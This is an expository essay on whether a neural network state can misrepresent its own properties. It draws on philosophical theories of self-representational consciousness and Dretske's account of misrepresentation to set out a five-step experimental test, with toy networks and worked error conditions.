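# Testing whether a network state can misrepresent itself

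## What it means for a network state to be wrong about itself

A state misrepresents itself when it represents one of its own properties incorrectly. Philosophers of mind came to this idea through theories of consciousness in which a conscious mental state represents both the world and itself. Many philosophers also hold that nothing can represent unless it can be wrong. Together, these views imply that a conscious state should be capable of being wrong about itself. Whether a state can misrepresent itself is more practical to study in artificial neural networks, because researchers can read and change any number in a network's internal state, which nobody can do with a brain. They can therefore investigate whether a particular pattern of activity represents its own properties or merely has them.

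### States, probes and steering

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by fixed weights and adds the results, applies a simple rule (often, replacing negative numbers with zero), and passes on a new list. The network's *state*, or activation pattern, written *h*, is the list of numbers in the network, or in a stated part of it, at one moment.

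*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network small enough to follow by hand. It has thirteen units: four inputs, two middle layers of four units each, and one output. The output is zero if both pairs of inputs match or both fail to match, and positive otherwise. The first middle layer compares the inputs within each pair. Its first unit computes the first input minus the second, its second unit computes the second minus the first, and the other two units do the same for the second pair, with negative results set to zero. When the input is (1, 0, 0, 0), the state of this layer is h = (1, 0, 0, 0). The unequal numbers in the first half of h mark a mismatch in the first pair of inputs, and the equal numbers in the second half mark a match in the second pair. Whatever feeds into this layer is upstream of it, and the later layers,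 which use its state as input, are the *downstream system*.

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict a property, either a category or a quantity, from a frozen network's activations. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that if a probe is expressive enough, a positive result can come from the probe itself. For that reason, *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses networks with random weights as a baseline.

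*Steering* changes the state, whereas a probe only reads it. While the network runs, a researcher adds a chosen list of numbers to the activations, often one that stands for some concept, and observes the effect on the output. Geiger and colleagues describe a blunter method, in which the researcher overwrites a value outright. If the researcher sets the first number in the little network's state to 0 and leaves the inputs alone, the output falls to zero, just as it would if both pairs had matched. The layer now marks a match that isn't there. This is an error about the inputs, but self-misrepresentation requires an error about the state.

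### Same-order and distinct-state theories

*The Same-Order Monitoring Theory of Consciousness* (Kriegel, 2007) sets out the starting argument that the theories of consciousness at issue share. If a person is wholly unaware of a mental state they are in, that state is unconscious, so a person in a conscious state must be aware of it. Being aware of something involves representing it, so the person must also represent the state. The philosopher Fred Dretske rejected this argument, denying that a person must be aware of a state for it to be conscious. Those who accept the argument disagree about where the representation is located.

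On David Rosenthal's theory, a person consciously sees a tomato when they also have a suitable thought about seeing it. The thought and the seeing are distinct states, and either could occur without the other. This is the *distinct-state* theory, usually called the higher-order theory.

The *same-order* theory denies that independence. In its strongest form, which goes back to Franz Brentano in 1874, a single state represents both the tomato and itself. Kriegel (2003), in *Consciousness, higher-order content, and the individuation of vehicles*, distinguishes the two theories by whether a conscious state represents its own occurrence or is accompanied by a numerically distinct representation of it. Rocco Gennaro and Robert Van Gulick hold a milder version, in which the awareness is a logical part of the conscious state. In Kriegel's illustration of this sense of "part", someone who is glad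 that the weather is nice thereby believes that the weather is nice, and the belief is not a separate mental act from the gladness.

In a network, a researcher applying the distinct-state theory would look for two activation patterns, one of which represents the other, while one applying the same-order theory would look for a single pattern that represents itself. Error is easy to picture with two patterns because they can fail to match. It is stranger with only one, but Kriegel allows for it. In a review of Kriegel's later book on the theory, the philosopher Levine describes a person whose visual state attributes red to a tomato while representing itself as attributing green. On Kriegel's view, the experience then has the quality of green.

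### Carrying information and being able to err

Philosophers emphasize error because they distinguish carrying information from representing. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, and smoke carries information about fire. On the standard view, as Egan explains in *How to Think about Mental Content*, such signs cannot misrepresent. If a tree grows two rings in one unusual year, a forester who counts them may get its age wrong, but the rings do not misrepresent it. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) states the general rule that information is always true, while a representation may not be.

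Dretske used "indicating" to mean carrying information. A state indicates a condition only if the condition holds, so false indication is impossible. In "Misrepresentation" (1986), he proposed that a state represents a condition when it has the *function* of indicating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that this leaves room for error because things do not always perform their functions.

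Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, counts a car's fuel gauge as a representational system because it has the function of indicating how much fuel is in the tank. If the needle sticks at full, it carries no information about the fuel, since it would point there whatever the tank held. The gauge can still be wrong because it still has that function. Without the function, the needle's position would not represent the fuel at all. Dretske separates the *topic* of a representation (what it is about) from its *comment* (how it represents that thing). The stuck gauge's topic is still the fuel in the tank, but its comment is false whenever the tank is not full.

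If a state represented whatever caused it, regardless of its function, it could never misrepresent anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Joan, who glimpses a small fox and believes that a cat is present. If her belief represents whatever causes beliefs of that type, it means "a cat or a small fox" and is therefore true.

Dretske wrote in 1988, in a passage that Egan quotes, that "the power to misrepresent, the capacity to get things wrong" defines representation. Many philosophers agree, and some trace the idea to Paul Grice in 1957. But Egan reports that Noam Chomsky thinks talk of error and misrepresentation has no significant place in a scientific theory of the mind.

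Dretske recognized a problem with appealing to functions, which is that the facts may not settle what something's function is. Certain ocean bacteria carry tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held near them makes them swim upward, which kills them. If the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, they have misrepresented where it is, but if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked correctly. The facts about the bacteria fit both descriptions. Networks raise the same problem, since an activation pattern can count as right or wrong depending on what one takes its function to be.

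This limits what a probe can establish. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts that a successful probe shows that a state carries correlational information about a property, but the property may not be the intended one. The paper discusses Levinstein and Herrmann's tests of probes meant to detect whether a language model represents a statement as true. The probes did poorly on certain negated statements, which suggested that they had picked up a feature that merely correlated with truth in the training sets. Even information about the intended property would not be enough to show representation. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that a system can share a great deal of information with a variable without containing any state that represents it. For representation, that paper also requires the system's later operations to be sensitive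 to what the state is about.

### A state and its own properties

It is unclear what it would mean for a network state to be wrong about itself. A fuel gauge can be wrong about a tank because the two are separate objects, so the gauge can read full when the tank is empty. A state isn't separate from itself in this way, and it always has exactly the properties it has. For example, the list (1, 0, 0, 0) necessarily has exactly one non-zero entry.

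Information does not help explain self-representation, because every state carries information about itself. A good enough probe can always recover anything that follows from the numbers in a state, such as its size or how many of its entries are zero. If that sufficed for self-representation, every activation pattern in every network would represent itself, and so would every other list of numbers. Causal theories of representation do not help either. Levine observes that states do not cause themselves, so on such theories either everything represents itself or nothing does. Even Dretske's 1984 definition refers to indicating how things stand with some *other* object, condition or magnitude, so self-representation is a special case that needs separate treatment.

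An ordinary sentence shows a way through:

> This sentence has six words.

The sentence "This sentence has six words" is only about itself, and it is false because it has five words. It has exactly the properties it has, but it can still be wrong about them, because the number it attributes to itself comes from the meaning of "six" and the number it actually has comes from counting. If "six" were changed to "five", the sentence would be true.

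A network state could have the same structure. Suppose the layer in the little network has a fifth unit, and later layers use its value as a count of the non-zero entries in the whole list of five. The state (1, 0, 0, 0, 2) is correct because two entries are non-zero, the first and the last. The state (1, 0, 0, 0, 3) is wrong because it also has two non-zero entries. The fifth entry is part of the list it describes, just as the word "six" is one of the words to count.

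The *target property* is the property that the state is supposed to represent, which in the example is the number of non-zero entries. Its *actual value*, t(h), is the value it has in state h, as measured independently. The *claimed value*, c(h), is the value that the state represents the property as having, when read by a method the researcher fixed in advance. The state is wrong when the two values differ by more than a set tolerance. If someone defines the claimed value as the actual value, the two can never differ, and the state has *trivial accuracy*, like Joan's belief about a cat or a small fox.

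A sentence that misstates its own word count proves only that self-reference does not by itself rule out error. It does not refute some philosophers' argument that the self-awareness in a conscious state is special and cannot go wrong.

### The order of a test

An experiment on a real network has to supply the settled meaning and independent count that English supplies for the sentence. The experiment has five steps.

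1. Choose the property. It might be the state's size, its origin or its reliability, so long as the researcher can measure it without consulting the state's claim about it.
2. Fix what the state claims, by settling which feature of the state carries the claim and how to read it. This has to come before the results. A researcher who picks the reading afterwards can make almost any state come out right or wrong, as with the bacteria.
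3. Induce a mismatch. Steering can alter the property while the claim stays put, or alter the claim while the property stays put.
4. Detect the mismatch by measuring both values, and check whether the downstream system acts on the claimed one. In the toy network, later layers that went on to look for a third non-zero entry would be doing so.
5. Exclude rival explanations. The intervention may simply have damaged the network, the claim may be about some earlier state, or the probe may have done the work.

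A state that passed the test would represent itself, but that would fall far short of showing that it is conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) calls representation alone "cheap and ubiquitous", since one can represent redness in Morse code without anything looking red to the telegraph. Representing itself is not enough either, because the false sentence about six words does that too. According to Levine, Kriegel's theory requires a state to represent itself *non-derivatively*, in the way that minds represent and printed words do not. If a number in a network counts as a claim only because a researcher has decided to read it as one, it seems to represent only in the way printed words do. Even a state that met Kriegel's condition would be evidence of consciousness only to someone who already accepted his theory, and Levine rejects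 it after a long review.

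## Can a state that represents itself be mistaken?

A person's awareness of their own mental state could be wrong in two ways. In *empty* misrepresentation, the state does not exist, as when someone is aware of seeing red but has no visual perception. In *partial* misrepresentation, the state exists but has different properties, as when someone perceives red but is aware of perceiving green. The false count in the toy network, (1, 0, 0, 0, 3), is partial because the list exists but has two non-zero entries instead of three.

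Some philosophers think a conscious state's awareness of itself cannot be mistaken, either because of the kind of content that awareness has or because of how the state's parts fit together. If they are right, testing a network for self-misrepresentation may be pointless, or may require studying the network outside its normal operation.

### Why some theorists want to rule out error

The motive comes from a dilemma that Levine posed for distinct-state theories and that Rosenthal (2018) restates in *Misrepresentation and Mental appearance*. Suppose a person has a sensation of red together with a thought that makes them aware of having a sensation of green. If the experience is like seeing red, the thought contributes nothing to it, and if it is like seeing green, the sensation contributes nothing. *Representationalisms* includes an imagined attempt to say what the experience is like: "Red.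 No, green. No, red…"

Rosenthal answers that the person experiences green, because on his theory the thought determines what the experience is like. The sensation has other effects, such as changing how fast the person reacts to later stimuli. He gives the same answer when there is no sensation.

Kidd (2009), in *Phenomenal consciousness with infallible self-representation*, has two objections to allowing misrepresentation. First, on the traditional understanding of experience, someone has an experience with a blue quality if and only if they are aware of a blue quality, and misrepresentation breaks that link. Second, the theory set out to explain consciousness by one mental state's representing another, but in an empty case, where the represented state doesn't exist, the representing state produces the experience by itself.

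Same-order theorists hoped to avoid these problems by putting the perception and the awareness of it into a single state. How much that helps depends on how the state represents itself.

### Contents that cannot differ from their objects

On what Kidd calls the *Russellian* model, the content of a representation is the object it represents, so error is impossible. He derives this from Leibniz's law, the principle that whatever is true of a thing is true of anything identical to it. If the object of a self-representation is a perception with a green quality, the content is identical to that perception and cannot be "red", which rules out partial error. Empty error is also ruled out, because if the perception did not exist, the content would not exist either, and there would be nothing to be false.

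In the test's notation, c(h) and t(h) become the same value. A researcher could impose the model on the toy network by stipulating that each list's claimed count of non-zero entries is its actual count. The claimed count for (1, 0, 0, 0, 3) would then be two, which is correct, but the 3 at the end would have no part in the claim. This accuracy is trivial because the stipulation guarantees it regardless of what the network does.

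Quotation leads to the same result in a less arbitrary way. Someone who writes about the word "swan" puts the word itself between quotation marks, so the expression contains the thing it refers to. Picciuto (2011), in *Addressing Higher-Order Misrepresentation with Quotational Thought*, proposes that a perception becomes conscious when a concept quotes it. The concept has the form "THE STATE" followed by a blank. An unconscious perception of a white swan, for example, becomes conscious when the person has a thought in which that perception fills the blank. Because the thought contains the perception itself instead of a description, it cannot exist without the perception or present it as other than it is. Picciuto therefore calls divergence between the two "theoretically impossible", whereas William Lycan, who defends a theory with two distinct states, says only that it is rare.

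Coleman (2015), in *Quotational higher-order thought theory*, compares ways to report what Florence shouted in a quarrel yesterday. Repeating her words risks getting them wrong, and playing a recording is safer. The best way would be to go back in a time machine and point at Florence as she shouts, because her own utterance would then serve as the report, and the report could not differ from it. Coleman thinks consciousness works like the time machine. A bare mental frame, "This state is present", encloses a perception and displays it. The frame has no sensory content of its own to conflict with the perception's, and an empty frame is not a thought. He also considers a perception of red enclosed in the frame "The qualitative opposite of this state is here". He argues that the person would still see red, just as a sign beside a chasm announcing its geographical opposite would not make anyone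 see a mountain.

However, quotation guarantees only what a claim is about. It does not guarantee that the claim is true. Kriegel has an example, which Coleman discusses, of a bridge with "under construction" painted on it. The bridge and the words together make a sentence, with the bridge itself as the subject. Nobody can be wrong about which bridge it concerns, but the sentence becomes false when the builders finish. Similarly, the sentence

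> "Socrates" has nine letters.

contains the very word it is about, and it is false. In Dretske's terms, quotation secures the topic and leaves the comment open. Coleman's frame avoids error because its only comment is that the quoted state is present, and even he allows that the mischievous frame might give someone a false belief. A network state that makes a claim about its own size, origin or reliability makes a fuller comment than that, and the comment can be false even if the state contains its own topic.

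### Rosenthal's reply to quotation

Rosenthal doubts that mental quotation can do what Coleman wants. He is answering a 2018 restatement of the view, but most of his objections also apply to Picciuto's version. On standard accounts, a word and its quotation marks form a single unit that only mentions the word, and the word inside plays no part in the unit's meaning. A perception quoted this way would add nothing to the awareness. Direct speech seems more promising because it both refers to someone's words and exhibits them, but Rosenthal sees no explanation of how a thought could do both with a perception. He also argues that the whole thought must still represent a type of quality, such as redness, or it could not make the person aware of being in a state of that type. If he is right, Coleman has not eliminated representation.

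Rosenthal also asks how many instances of redness there are. If the awareness contains a second instance, separate from the one in the perception, then some mechanism has to make the two match, and that mechanism could fail. If there is only one, someone has to explain how it belongs to both the perception and the awareness. Saying that both are aspects of a single state doesn't help. Conscious sensations of red, green and blue share the property of being conscious but differ in their color qualities, so Rosenthal concludes that being conscious is a different property from being a sensation of red, and that a single state could have the two properties without their matching. He grants that his questions may have good answers, but he thinks the guarantee against error is a stipulation until someone gives them.

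In a neural network, a later layer can hold a copy of an earlier layer's activations or read the originals directly. The copy's numbers can differ from the originals, an error that can't occur when the layer reads the originals. But every layer reads the activations of the layer before it, so if direct reading were enough for quotation, every layer would quote its predecessor and quotation would be as common as information. Coleman also requires a frame whose function is to display particular states to the rest of the system, though he says he has no detailed account of that function.

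Rosenthal believes that people do misrepresent their own mental states. Some dental patients think they feel pain during drilling even though an anaesthetic or a missing nerve makes pain impossible. They probably feel vibration and fear, which they mistake for pain. Someone who glances at a crowd is aware of the shirts only as red or blue, although the viewer's visual states presumably register particular shades. People also report more intense pain when they think someone is hurting them on purpose, even if the stimulus is the same.

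These cases are suggestive but not conclusive. Picciuto would say that the dental patients miscategorize a sensation before it becomes conscious, while Coleman would say that they feel the sensation as it is but misclassify it in thought. In the case of deliberate harm, Rosenthal presumes that identical stimuli cause identical pains, but believing that someone means to hurt you might make the pain itself worse. None of the cases includes a measurement of the underlying state that doesn't depend on the person's awareness of it.

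### Kriegel's complex

Kriegel claims a "constitutive, non-contingent connection" between a conscious state and the awareness of it, but his developed theory does not treat the two as identical. A conscious state has two parts, a perception and an awareness that represents the perception, which together form a *complex*. A mere sum exists as long as its parts do, but a complex also needs its parts to stand in the right relation. A molecule, for example, ceases to exist when its atoms drift apart, even though the atoms survive. The perception could exist without the awareness, and perhaps the awareness without the perception, but the conscious state needs both parts and the right relation between them.

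Kriegel uses *indirect* representation to get from one part of a state representing another part to a state that represents itself. A painting of the front of a house directly represents the front and thereby indirectly represents the house. The principle is that if X represents Y, and Y is highly integrated into a complex Z, then X indirectly represents Z. The awareness represents the perception, and the perception is integrated into the conscious state, so the awareness indirectly represents the whole conscious state, including itself. Kriegel speculates that synchronized firing could provide the integration. Neurons in one visual area would represent red, neurons at the front of the brain would represent the increased firing in that visual area, and the two groups would fire in step.

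The structure excludes empty misrepresentation, because without a perception there is no complex and therefore no conscious state that could misrepresent itself. It allows partial misrepresentation, because the bond requires both parts to exist but does not require the awareness to be accurate. Picciuto points out that synchronized firing could bind a perception of a circle to an awareness of it as a perception of a square. Kriegel accepts this, and in a passage from his 2009 book that Coleman quotes, he calls it "perfectly coherent" that a state should represent itself as being a way it is not.

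Coleman doubts that the complex rules out even empty error. He imagines an Apple employee who represents the company with a picture of Steve Jobs, not knowing that Jobs has just left for Microsoft. The picture still seems to represent Apple. If indirect representation can outlast the integration it was based on, an awareness could go on representing the whole state after the perception had gone. On Kriegel's view, the awareness determines what the experience is like, so the person would notice no change. Kriegel can reply that whatever is left is no longer the same complex, which is true by his definition but gives no reason to think that the experience would stop.

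Phillips (2014), in *Indirect representation and the self-representational theory of consciousness*, also objects to the principle of indirect representation itself. He presents counterexamples and argues that cases like the painted house can be explained without indirect representation. The principle does seem too permissive. A close-up photograph of a spark plug doesn't obviously represent a car, however well integrated the plug is into the engine. If Phillips is right, Kriegel's conscious state contains a part that represents another part, but the state as a whole does not represent itself, and any error in it is one part misrepresenting another.

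An experiment on a network can avoid this dispute by using a claim about the whole pattern. If the fifth entry of the toy list counted only the first four entries, one would need Kriegel's principle to say that the list represented itself. The fifth entry described earlier counts all five, so it is directly about the whole list.

### Weisberg's objection

Weisberg (2008), in *Same old, same old*, argues that the same-order theory does not escape the problem it was partly designed to solve. Kidd explains the argument against Kriegel using the person who perceives red and is aware of perceiving green, with the perception and the awareness now combined in one complex. According to Kriegel, the experience is of green. The green then comes entirely from the awareness, and the perception's own quality makes no difference to what the experience is like. Rosenthal's theory has the same result with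 two separate states, so both of the earlier complaints also apply to Kriegel's. The quality of the perception does not determine the quality of the experience, although the traditional view says it should, and the relation between the parts, which was supposed to explain consciousness, plays no role.

Coleman argues that the problem extends to accurate awareness too, so it would not help Kriegel much if such errors were rare. He compares awareness to a sheet of blue velvet with a rabbit-shaped figure pressed up into it from below. An onlooker above sees a rabbit shape, and would still see it if someone took the figure away and the velvet was stiff enough to hold its form. The onlooker was therefore only ever seeing velvet, even when the figure was there. In the same way, if the awareness could produce an experience of green without a green perception, it also produces the experience when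 the perception is present, and the person is never really conscious of the perception.

Rosenthal thinks this requirement for awareness is too strong. Someone aware of a table has a representation of the table in their mind, not the table itself, and Rosenthal sees no reason why awareness of one's own mental states should be different.

Weisberg's argument shows that if a state can be wrong about itself, the same-order theory has no advantage over the higher-order theory on this point. It does not show that such error is impossible, and Weisberg, who supports the higher-order theory, can accept it. To regain the advantage, a same-order theorist has to rule out partial error as well as empty error.

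### Kidd's four kinds of content

Gennaro claimed that the awareness in a conscious state is infallible, but Kidd objects that he did not explain why. Kidd tries to give an explanation that a naturalist could accept. Naturalists hope to build representation out of relations such as causation. These relations could have been otherwise, so a representation built from them should be one that could have been false. Kidd therefore looks for *contingent* infallibility, in which error is logically possible but the structure of conscious states rules it out in this world. On the Russellian model, error is logically impossible, which would make the infallibility *necessary*.

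Kidd considers four kinds of content that the awareness might have. An indefinite description, such as "a perception with a blue quality", applies to any such perception, whenever it occurs. A definite description applies to at most one perception, but that could be one from yesterday that is quite different from the one now accompanying the awareness. Neither kind guarantees that the awareness matches the perception it accompanies. Russellian content does guarantee a match, but it makes the match necessary, and Kidd thinks this would suit a naturalist only on the controversial view that causal relations are necessary.

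Kidd accepts the fourth kind, which is *indexical* and *neo-Fregean*. "Indexical" means that what it refers to depends on the context, as with "I" and "here". "Neo-Fregean" means that, unlike Russellian content, it is distinct from the object it represents. Kidd takes the details from the philosopher David Kaplan, who gave each indexical word a *character*, a rule that determines its content from the context of use. The rule for "I" is that it refers to whoever is speaking or writing, so "I am blue" has a different content when Jones utters it than when Smith does. Once the context has determined the content, one can ask whether it is true in the actual situation and whether it would have been true in others.

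Kaplan's example is "I am here now". Anyone who says it says something true, because the words refer to the speaker, the place and the time of the utterance. It isn't a necessary truth, though, since the speaker could have been somewhere else.

Under Kidd's rule, awareness within a complex mental state represents the qualities of whatever perception accompanies it. This prevents empty error, where the represented perception doesn't exist, because the rule gives awareness content only inside a complex, and every complex contains a perception. The rule is also supposed to prevent partial error, where awareness gets the perception's qualities wrong, because the content depends on the perception that is actually there. This infallibility is contingent, because such complexes need not have existed.

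### Does Kidd's answer work?

Kidd's argument is weakest on partial error. Kidd also discusses the indexical sentence "I am my father's first son". The rule for "I" ensures that the sentence is about the speaker, but the sentence is false if he has an elder brother. "I am here now" cannot be false in this way, only because it attributes nothing to the speaker beyond what the context guarantees. Similarly, an awareness with the content "this quality, whatever it is" cannot be wrong about the perception's color, but it doesn't attribute a color to the perception either. If the content is "green", the awareness can be wrong, because the perception may be red. Kidd stipulates a rule on which the awareness represents the quality that is there, but the comparison with "I" and "here" does not explain how it does so.

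It is also doubtful whether Kidd has left room for the kind of error an experiment needs, in which a state actually occurs and is wrong when it does. Suppose Jones says "I am here now" in Leeds. What he said could have been false, because he might have been in York. But if he had said "I am here now" in York, he would have been right, so he does not make his original claim in the situation where it is false. Kidd does mention possibilities in which someone would utter the sentence falsely, but they are stranger ones, such as worlds with a different structure of space and time.

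A post on the Brains blog, *Same-Order Theories and the Failure of Phenomenal Intimacy*, raises two further objections. The first is that Kidd's rule gives the same-order theory no advantage, because a higher-order theorist could apply it to a separate thought about the perception. The second concerns a possible creature with an empty self-representation. If there is something it is like to be that creature, the awareness is enough for experience on its own, which is the objection Kidd made to his rivals. Kidd can reply that, on his rule, an awareness outside a complex has no content to contribute to experience. But this reply implies that separating the awareness from its perception would leave no claim at all, rather than a false one.

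Finally, Kidd suggests that the rule for awareness comes from the same natural forces that shape other biological functions. Things with functions can malfunction, as Dretske's stuck fuel gauge does. If a natural mechanism makes awareness match perception, it would probably break sometimes in this world, not only in worlds with a different structure of space and time. The most defensible version of contingent infallibility is therefore that errors do not occur while the mechanism is working.

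### What the three views imply for an experiment

The toy network can be made contingently infallible. Suppose every input is 0 or 1, and the network sets the fifth entry to the sum of the other four plus one. The fifth entry then always equals the number of non-zero entries in the state. For example, (1, 0, 0, 0) becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 2), which has two non-zero entries, (0, 0, 0, 0) becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), which has one, and (1, 0, 1, 0) becomes (1, 0, 1, 0, 3), which has three. This accuracy is not trivial, because the claimed value comes from the fifth entry and the actual value comes from counting. If a researcher changes the rule to add two instead of one, the first state becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 3), which is wrong because it has only two non-zero entries. If the researcher instead keeps the original rule and changes the first input from 1 to 3, the state becomes (3, 0, 0, 0, 4), where the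 claimed value is four and the actual value is two.

| View | In normal running | When the structure that secures accuracy is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary infallibility | No errors | No errors |
| Contingent infallibility | No errors | Errors, or no claim at all |
| Ordinary fallibility | Some errors | Errors, probably more often |

If a state's claims about itself are true by definition, no experiment can test whether they are accurate. If a researcher reported that the claimed and actual values differed, a defender of this view would answer that the researcher must have misread the claim.

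Contingent infallibility and ordinary fallibility are both testable, but normal running may not be enough to tell them apart. If a researcher finds no errors in 3,000 independent runs, the true error rate could still be as high as about one in a thousand, at 95 per cent confidence. That would fit a view like Lycan's, on which misrepresentation is rare but does happen. Breaking the structure gives better evidence for contingent infallibility if errors appear only when it is broken. But the theorist has to specify the structure in advance. Otherwise they could dismiss any error in normal running by saying the structure must have been broken. There is also no misrepresentation if the network stops representing itself when the structure is broken.

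### How an infallibilist can reply

A philosopher who thinks that inner awareness cannot err can reject a test that requires error. Coleman agrees that natural representations can misrepresent, but he says the requirement does not apply to awareness because it displays its object rather than representing it. *From self-representation to self-acquaintance* similarly holds that people are acquainted with differences in their experience and do not merely represent them. These replies are consistent, but they give up the claim that awareness represents the conscious state. An experiment that found no self-representation in a network would not be evidence against either view, nor would finding some be evidence for them.

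According to Kidd, Gennaro replies by distinguishing introspection from the awareness that belongs to every conscious state. Introspection can be wrong, as when someone who is jealous thinks they are angry, but the awareness in an ordinary conscious state cannot. If a network gave a false report about itself, Gennaro could say that the mistake was in something like introspection. This is another reason for an experiment to exclude claims about an earlier state.

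Kriegel can accept partial error and still say that nobody is wrong about what their experience is like, because on his theory the awareness determines what the experience is like. A difference between c(h) and t(h) would show only that the state had misrepresented one of its underlying properties.

An experiment could do the most damage to Kidd's theory. He could insist that a fair test must break the complex, since he does not expect errors in an intact one. But he would then have to say which features of a network make two activation patterns a complex, and an error in a network that still had those features would count against his theory.

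## Choosing the property and writing the error condition

An error can count against a theory such as Kidd's only if someone has said beforehand what an error would be. A state h is wrong when its claimed and actual values differ by more than a tolerance, ε:

> |c(h) − t(h)| > ε

The bars denote the absolute difference. The two values need the same units, and the tolerance should be no smaller than the uncertainty in measuring t(h). If the property has only two possible values, a researcher can code them as 0 and 1, and any tolerance below 1 gives the same results.

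A researcher can write this error condition even for a state that could never be wrong, or one that could never be right. A list of four numbers is enough to show both cases.

### A state that claims a length

Suppose the state is h = (3, 4, 0, x) and the target property is the length of the whole list, treated as an arrow in four dimensions. By Pythagoras's theorem, the length is the square root of the sum of the squares:

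> t(h) = √(3² + 4² + 0² + x²) = √(25 + x²)

The last number, x, represents the claimed length. Later layers treat a 12 there as a length of 13 and scale other values in proportion, so c(h) = (13/12)x.

At x = 12 the claimed length is 13, and the actual length is √169, which is also 13, so the state is right. At x = 6 the claimed length is 6.5 and the actual length is √61, or about 7.81, so the state is wrong by about 1.31. With a tolerance of 0.1, the state counts as right whenever x lies between about 11.4 and 12.6.

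Suppose later layers use the last number unchanged, so that c(h) = x. The state can never be exactly right, because √(25 + x²) is always greater than x. The gap shrinks as x grows, from 1.81 at x = 6 to just under 0.1 at x = 125. With a tolerance of 0.1, lists with x of 125 or more would therefore pass, even though the claim is too low in every one.

If the researcher instead defines c(h) as √(25 + x²), the state can never be wrong, so its accuracy is again trivial. At x = 6, c(h) would be 7.81, which is correct, but the 6 itself would no longer be the claim.

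### What a capacity for error requires

The researcher has to fix c without using t. Defining c as t would break this rule, and so, less obviously, would training a probe on the whole list to predict its length and treating the probe's output as the claim. A good enough probe would be right about every state, and a worse probe's errors would be its own rather than the state's.

Neuroscience has a good example of a reading that stays fixed. Neurons change how strongly they respond after prolonged exposure to a stimulus. Seriès, Stocker and Simoncelli (2009) simulated this as a change in gain, the factor that scales a neuron's response, and considered an "unaware" decoder that still interprets the responses as if the gain had not changed. Its predictions were consistent with people's misperceptions of motion direction and contrast, although the simulations could not single out the source of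 the bias. Those errors are about the stimulus, but an error about the state would arise in the same way, when the state changes and the reading of it does not.

The claimed and actual values also have to covary over normal running, because a unit stuck at 12 is still right whenever the other three numbers happen to be (3, 4, 0). In the length example, x is part of the length, so if only x varies, even the unsuitable reading c(h) = x rises and falls with the actual length. The researcher therefore has to vary the other three numbers too. If a is the length of those three taken alone, the state is right when x = 2.4a. For (6, 8, 0), a is 10, so x should be 24, which makes the claimed and actual lengths both 26. A network that sets x this way, rather than always writing 12, has a claim that follows the property.

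A claim can covary perfectly with the truth and still be wrong every time, for example by always being 2 too high. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The wearer's visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's, yet the wearer at first reaches left for an object on the right. A measure of information would not detect this mistake. This is one reason to take c from how the later layers use the state rather than from what a probe can extract.

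Finally, the network has to be able to reach both accurate and inaccurate states. If the claim never matches the property, the researcher has most likely misread a number that stands for something else. A claim that always matches may be trivially accurate, or the network's structure may guarantee the match, as in the toy network that always wrote the correct count. A researcher who says that a state "can" be wrong should therefore say whether ordinary inputs are enough to make it wrong.

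### The claim is part of what it describes

The list's actual length depends on the length written into it. At x = 6, the actual length is 7.81. Correcting the state to claim 7.81 requires setting x to 7.21, but this increases the actual length to 8.77, so the claim is still wrong.

The state is exactly right only when x solves

> x = (12/13)√(25 + x²)

A solution to an equation of this form is a *fixed point*, a number that the right-hand side returns unchanged. If x is 12, the right-hand side is 12. If x is 6, the right-hand side is 7.21, and feeding each result back in gives 8.10, 8.79 and so on towards 12. After thirteen rounds, the claim is within 0.1 of the actual length. A network that computes its state in a single pass cannot make these repeated corrections, but it can instead calculate 2.4a from the other three numbers before it writes the last one.

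There may be one fixed point, several or none. If later layers multiply x by k, the only accurate value is 5/√(k² − 1) when k is greater than 1, and there is none otherwise. The toy network's count of non-zero entries can have two fixed points. When the first four entries are all zero, the list (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) correctly represents itself as having no non-zero entries, and (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) correctly represents itself as having one.

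The circularity disappears if x stands for the length of the first three numbers only, because the actual value is then 5 whatever x is. But the list would then represent itself only if Kriegel's disputed principle holds.

### Kinds of target property

Length and sparsity (the share of units that are silent) are *intrinsic* properties, meaning that a researcher can calculate them from the numbers in the state alone. Accuracy becomes trivial most easily for these properties, because anything that reads the whole state can do the same calculation. To prevent this, the researcher can confine the claim to one part of the state, as in the example.

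A *historical* property concerns where the state came from, such as whether the network computed it from the input or a researcher inserted it. The researcher knows the actual value from the record of the experiment. The toy network can compute (1, 0, 0, 0) from its inputs, but a researcher could also insert those numbers when all the inputs are 0. The claimed value depends only on the numbers, so it is the same on both occasions, while the actual value differs. The state must therefore be wrong on at least one of them. Strictly, t(h) here means the property's value on a particular occasion, since h alone does not determine it.

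It is therefore easy to arrange for a network state to be wrong about a historical property, but harder to make the state covary with that property. In normal running nobody inserts anything, so a unit permanently set to "computed" would always be right without tracking anything. To get covariation, the researcher could train the network on a mixture of computed and inserted states and count that as its normal running. The unit can still end up trivially accurate if "inserted" comes to mean "unlike the patterns this network usually computes", because that describes the state's activation values rather than its history.

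To check a claim about a *predictive* property, such as which output will follow, the researcher lets the network keep running and observes the output. If the network samples its outputs, as language models usually do, the actual value is a probability, and estimating it may take many runs from the same state. The claim becomes trivially accurate if the researcher counts any activity that leads to the output "yes" as a prediction of "yes". A prediction can also come true because later layers act on it, as a rumour that a bank will fail can cause the failure. That accuracy is not trivial, because different wiring would make the prediction false. If the later layers always did the opposite of what the state predicted, the state could never be right.

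*Statistical* properties, such as the reliability of an estimate, belong to a set of cases. Each estimate has its own error, but its reliability depends on how widely similar estimates scatter. The usual measure is the variance, the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean. Measuring the variance well takes many runs. If the errors follow a bell curve, a variance calculated from 50 runs has a standard error of about 20 per cent.

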